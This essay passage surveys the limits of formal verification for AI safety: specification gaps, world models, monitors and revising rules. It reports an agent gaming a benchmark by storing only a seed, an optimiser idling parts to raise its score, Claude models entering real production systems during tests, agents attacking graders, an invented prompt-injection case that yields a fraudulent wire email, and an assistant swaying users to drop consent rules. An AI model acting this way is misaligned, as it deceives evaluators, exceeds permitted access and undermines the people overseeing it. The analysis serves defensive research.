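Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do. One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This matters less for guaranteed safe AI, which checks what the network produces. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a verifier for legal moves could be simple even if the player is complicated. But there is no similarly short set of rules for identifying harmful advice.

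The more serious objection is that someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and others can challenge them. That is an advantage when people can check the assumptions, as when a warehouse owner can find out whether anyone runs on the loading floor. But nobody can check that a model includes every way a message might affect its reader.

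Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI only needs to predict the results of the plan it has chosen, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might submit. People also have to be able to audit the verifier's model, and an accurate model inside a neural network may be unreadable.

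Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should have to verify formally that their products are safe for humans. According to Hatfield-Dodds, this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more modest example, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Supporters have also suggested rejecting any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body but would block some useful gene therapies. The narrower versions are easier to prove but cover fewer kinds of harm.

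Critics add that a physical simulation needs starting data that nobody can collect, such as a complete map of a brain. Such data isn't always necessary. In the warehouse robot example, a limit on how fast people walk requires no knowledge of their brains. It is much less clear what comparable limit would apply to the effect of a persuasive argument. Supporters largely accept this, and consider the approach a poor fit for chatbots but a better one for power grids and supply chains.

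A proof about a machine's design also has to apply to the machine a customer receives, which may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that detect tampering and erase their cryptographic keys, so that a tampered sensor can no longer pass as genuine. This helps only against tampering that the sensors can detect.

Some advocates would avoid the problem by using AI only to write verified software tools. Hatfield-Dodds likes such tools but doubts they can replace general AI systems, because machine learning will do some jobs better. People can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

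Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has backed the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. The work it has funded includes developing a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty. AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs, which makes the verifier easier to build, but the world model and the specification still need evidence from outside the proof.

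### Three gaps in a software project

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, analyse the same problem in software written by AI agents. An agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass.

R is the list of requirements, and M is a model of the conditions in which the program will run. The evaluator may be a set of tests, a human reviewer or a proof checker. People need the program to do what they intend in the real world, and neither R nor M fully captures this.

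The main example is a key-value store, a program that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. An agent asked to speed one up increased its throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the agent's program stored only the rule's starting number, or seed, and recalculated each value when a test requested it.

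| Gap | What differs | In the key-value store | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What people want and what they wrote down | Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values it receives | No |
| Model gap | The real world and the model of it | The model contained only predictable values | No |
| Evaluation gap | The written requirements and what the evaluator enforces | None needed, since the program met its stated requirements | Yes |

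A formal proof would not have exposed the trick. Krentsel and colleagues write that such a proof "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". The program returned the right value for every request in the model, so a theorem stating this would have been true.

Random test values would have made this program fail the benchmark, but the requirements would still have been incomplete. A program that kept all its values in temporary memory could pass the new benchmark and lose everything in a power cut. The test values and the requirements therefore need separate fixes. In another case, an optimiser that had to balance the load between parts of an AI model improved its score by sending some parts no work. A perfect model of the environment would not have prevented this, because the objective didn't require every part to do some work.

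False assumptions about the environment can lead to much worse harm than a bad program. Krentsel and colleagues report that in three of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic's Claude models got into the production systems of real organisations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. The models carried on as though the real systems were part of the exercise.

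The gaps also affect the benchmarks used to judge coding agents. SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports and tests their repairs. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Pradel and Liu, which found that 7.8% of the patches the benchmark had accepted failed the developers' own tests. Lenient tests are an evaluation gap, which a proof could close if the requirements specified the behaviour that the tests miss. A proof would not fix vague bug reports, which are a requirement gap.

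### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the written requirements permit exactly the behaviour that people would accept. There are too many possible behaviours to record a judgement about each one. People also leave obvious things unsaid, as with the key-value store, and some of their preferences form only when they see a program at work. Developers could instead train a system to predict people's judgements, but many such systems would match every recorded judgement and still make different predictions about the next case.

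More fundamentally, certifying that the model gap is closed would require showing that the model omits nothing important, and reasoning within the model can't show that. A more detailed model has the same problem with whatever it still leaves out. Developers can test the program in the world instead, but they learn only about conditions that arise during the test, and they can't safely cause a large power failure to see what happens. Conditions also change after the test, for example when a driver update leaves a graphics chip with less memory than the program needs.

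Krentsel and colleagues make this argument about open and changing systems, and it concerns only what can be certified. A specification may capture everything its users care about even though nobody can prove that it does, or it may omit something that never matters. But an agent that tries thousands of programs against the same evaluator is more likely to find an omission that matters than a person who writes one program. Adding automated reviewers may not help, because reviewers that work from the same requirements and model can miss the same things.

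### An adder and a theorem

Both gaps can close when people want something narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns

(x + y) mod 256,

the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. If this output is all that anyone cares about, and the circuit is an ideal one that follows Boolean logic exactly, the formula states the whole requirement. The model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

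The adder's specification makes 44 the correct output for 200 and 100. A shopkeeper who builds the circuit into a till wants 300, so there is a requirement gap again, although the circuit has not changed. The same gap appears if somebody cares how fast the adder works. A physical chip can also overheat, unlike the ideal circuit. Similar gaps appeared when the gridworld's diamonds became real stones in a warehouse.

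Mathematics is the largest field in which the model gap nearly disappears, because its objects are already formal. Smith made an exception for mathematics in 1985. If a proof checker such as Lean is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that withdrawals never make an account balance negative, and a programmer represents balances in Lean as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0" is then provable for every withdrawal, even one larger than the balance, so the proof gives the bank no protection against overdrafts.

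Krentsel and colleagues describe one way to check such translations, which is to test whether independent formal versions of the same conjecture are logically equivalent. If they are not, at least one version is wrong. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the versions are right, because two programmers can make the same mistake, such as both choosing natural numbers for the balance.

### Checking what a specification means

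*claimcheck* (2026) gives an example from programming. A specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in increasing order, but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

Requiring a sorting program's output to contain "the same items" as its input is still not enough if that means the same set of items. A program given 3, 1, 2, 1 could then return 1, 2, 3, which drops the second 1. The specification has to require each item to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

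*claimcheck* looks for such faults by comparing the original request with an English account of what the formal specification guarantees, written without reference to the request. A language model shown the request and the specification together could read the intended meaning into a specification that lacks it. Writing the account separately should make this harder. The final comparison is still a matter of judgement, and the tool cannot check for anything the request leaves out.

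A case in *SWE-Proof* (2026) shows how a plausible specification can omit required behaviour. In this benchmark, language models must fix real software problems and supply machine-checked proofs. One program that handled dates had to output "0-0-0" for one kind of error and a string built from the date for another. The model's specification left out the output text and treated both errors as one generic fallback. The verifier accepted it. All three judges in a later audit rejected it, although all four properties that a machine could check held.

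The judges saw a reference solution and the names of hidden tests, so they could compare the specification with known correct behaviour. Users often won't have this help, because there may be no reference solution when an AI system solves a new problem.

Specifications are hard to write for people who know the subject but not the formal language. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) call translating that knowledge into formal language a bottleneck. A doctor may know exactly under what conditions a drug is dangerous and still be unable to tell whether a page of logic describes those conditions correctly.

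### Putting a number on infidelity

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a measure of how often this kind of translation fails. Suppose an automatic gate admits an AI-made product, such as a computer-aided design, if the product passes a formal check Ŝ. The engineers' actual requirement is R. The *specification-fidelity residual* is

γ = P(Ŝ is met and R is not | the gate admits the product).

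If 2% of the outputs the flawed sorting specification allows are empty lists where the user needed a sorted one, and the rest are correct, γ is 2%.

The measure helps to determine whether a verified AI process is better than the one it replaces. If the checker is sound and rejected cases go to a fallback that does as well as the old process, the change in the proportion of satisfactory results is

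P(admitted) × (q − γ),

where q is the old process's failure rate on the cases that the gate admits. Suppose the gate admits 80% of cases and the old process would have failed in 5% of those. If γ is 2%, the new process improves the overall success rate by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percentage points. If γ is 8%, it lowers the success rate by 2.4 points, even though every admitted product passed a sound check.

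Estimating γ requires someone who can recognise a failure that the formal check missed. The requirement must also be yes-or-no, and similar cases must recur, so the measure doesn't apply to a single unusual decision. Tan's figures for a related error rate suggest how much work this takes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to examine 299 independent admitted cases and find no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need 2,995.

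If developers train an AI system to pass the gate, γ may rise, which would make such an estimate out of date, as with rewards based on a tampering detector. Tan also stresses that an expert's approval of a formal specification doesn't show that γ is zero. Approval establishes who is responsible for the translation, but showing that the translation is accurate requires separate evidence.

### Monitoring the assumptions

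A guarantee is easier to use safely if its assumptions are written down and somebody knows what to do when there isn't enough evidence for one of them. Tan tried this on the design of an aircraft wing spar. The AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and a later simulation produced favourable stress values. The simulation divides the spar into a mesh of small pieces, and there wasn't enough evidence that a finer mesh would give the same answer. The workflow therefore didn't mark the stress criteria as passed and referred them to an engineer.

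Other assumptions need checking while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system for signs that its world model is wrong and handing control to a simpler backup system if they appear. A self-driving car can't just switch itself off on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state. The backup's guarantee should rest on weaker assumptions, because it takes over when the stronger ones have failed.

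Monitoring is useful even for a system with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on conditions that the monitor can check. In the warehouse, the monitor would measure how fast people move. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the assumption about their speed has failed before anyone is hurt. The runner and the robot can together cover 2 metres in the half second the robot takes to stop, so the monitor has to raise the alarm while they are still more than 2 metres apart.

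Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a short time and verifying it again before it continues. This helps when people or monitors find new information between periods, such as a sensor reading that reveals a mistake in the model. Shorter periods alone don't reduce the total risk. With an ε of 0.001, a hundred periods of ten steps have the same 37% chance of passing without a model error as one period of 1,000 steps.

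Krentsel and colleagues warn that a monitor built from the same requirements and model may share their omissions, so operators should add independent sources of data. At Thule, an alarm for the rising moon would have required someone to anticipate it. A general comparison between predicted and observed signals might catch some events that nobody anticipated, but only if they show up in the data. The monitor is also a measurement, so a capable agent might be able to tamper with it, as coding agents have already attacked graders.

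In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of an online banking system written with AI help, the proofs cover the specification but don't establish that the generated code follows it. Assertions in the running program fill part of this gap by reporting violations as they happen. But they check only the paths the program takes, so a fault in a rare kind of transfer may go unnoticed until a customer makes one.

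### Revising a specification after deployment

When a system does something that people reject, Krentsel and colleagues want the developers to fix both the program and whatever allowed the behavior. For the key-value store, they would add the missing storage requirement, use unpredictable values in the benchmark and possibly monitor whether each returned value matches the one a client wrote. They would then release the new version to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. They also recommend that systems ask people about unfamiliar cases before acting. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before paying its first one above $1,000.

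Kumar and Jha describe an invented case in which an assistant at a financial firm works without trouble for four months, then reads a news article containing hidden instructions and drafts an email telling a client to wire money to an attacker. The firm had no rule that let the assistant use news articles in a summary but not as the source of a recommendation to act. Such a rule is easy to write after the incident, and software could then enforce it.

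*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that specifications must be revised because they become dangerous when they stop responding to the process they govern. One example is an assistant that must obtain consent before it takes important actions. At first, explicit approval is a good test of consent. If the assistant later becomes skilled at winning people's trust, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The specification's wording is the same, but approval has become a worse measure of consent. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

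Revising a specification carries a risk that keeping it fixed avoids, because an agent that can influence people's reactions can influence the next version of the rules. For example, an assistant that has won its users' trust might persuade them that a rule requiring their consent is out of date. Developers therefore have to protect the revision process as well as the specification.

To learn from a failure, people must also be able to survive it. Krentsel and colleagues would restrict an agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question, and would require explicit approval for anything irreversible. Smith similarly argued in 1985 that acting on a model can reveal its faults, provided that people can recover from the mistake. A counter-attack in 1960 would have revealed the fault in the Thule model too late for anyone to correct it.
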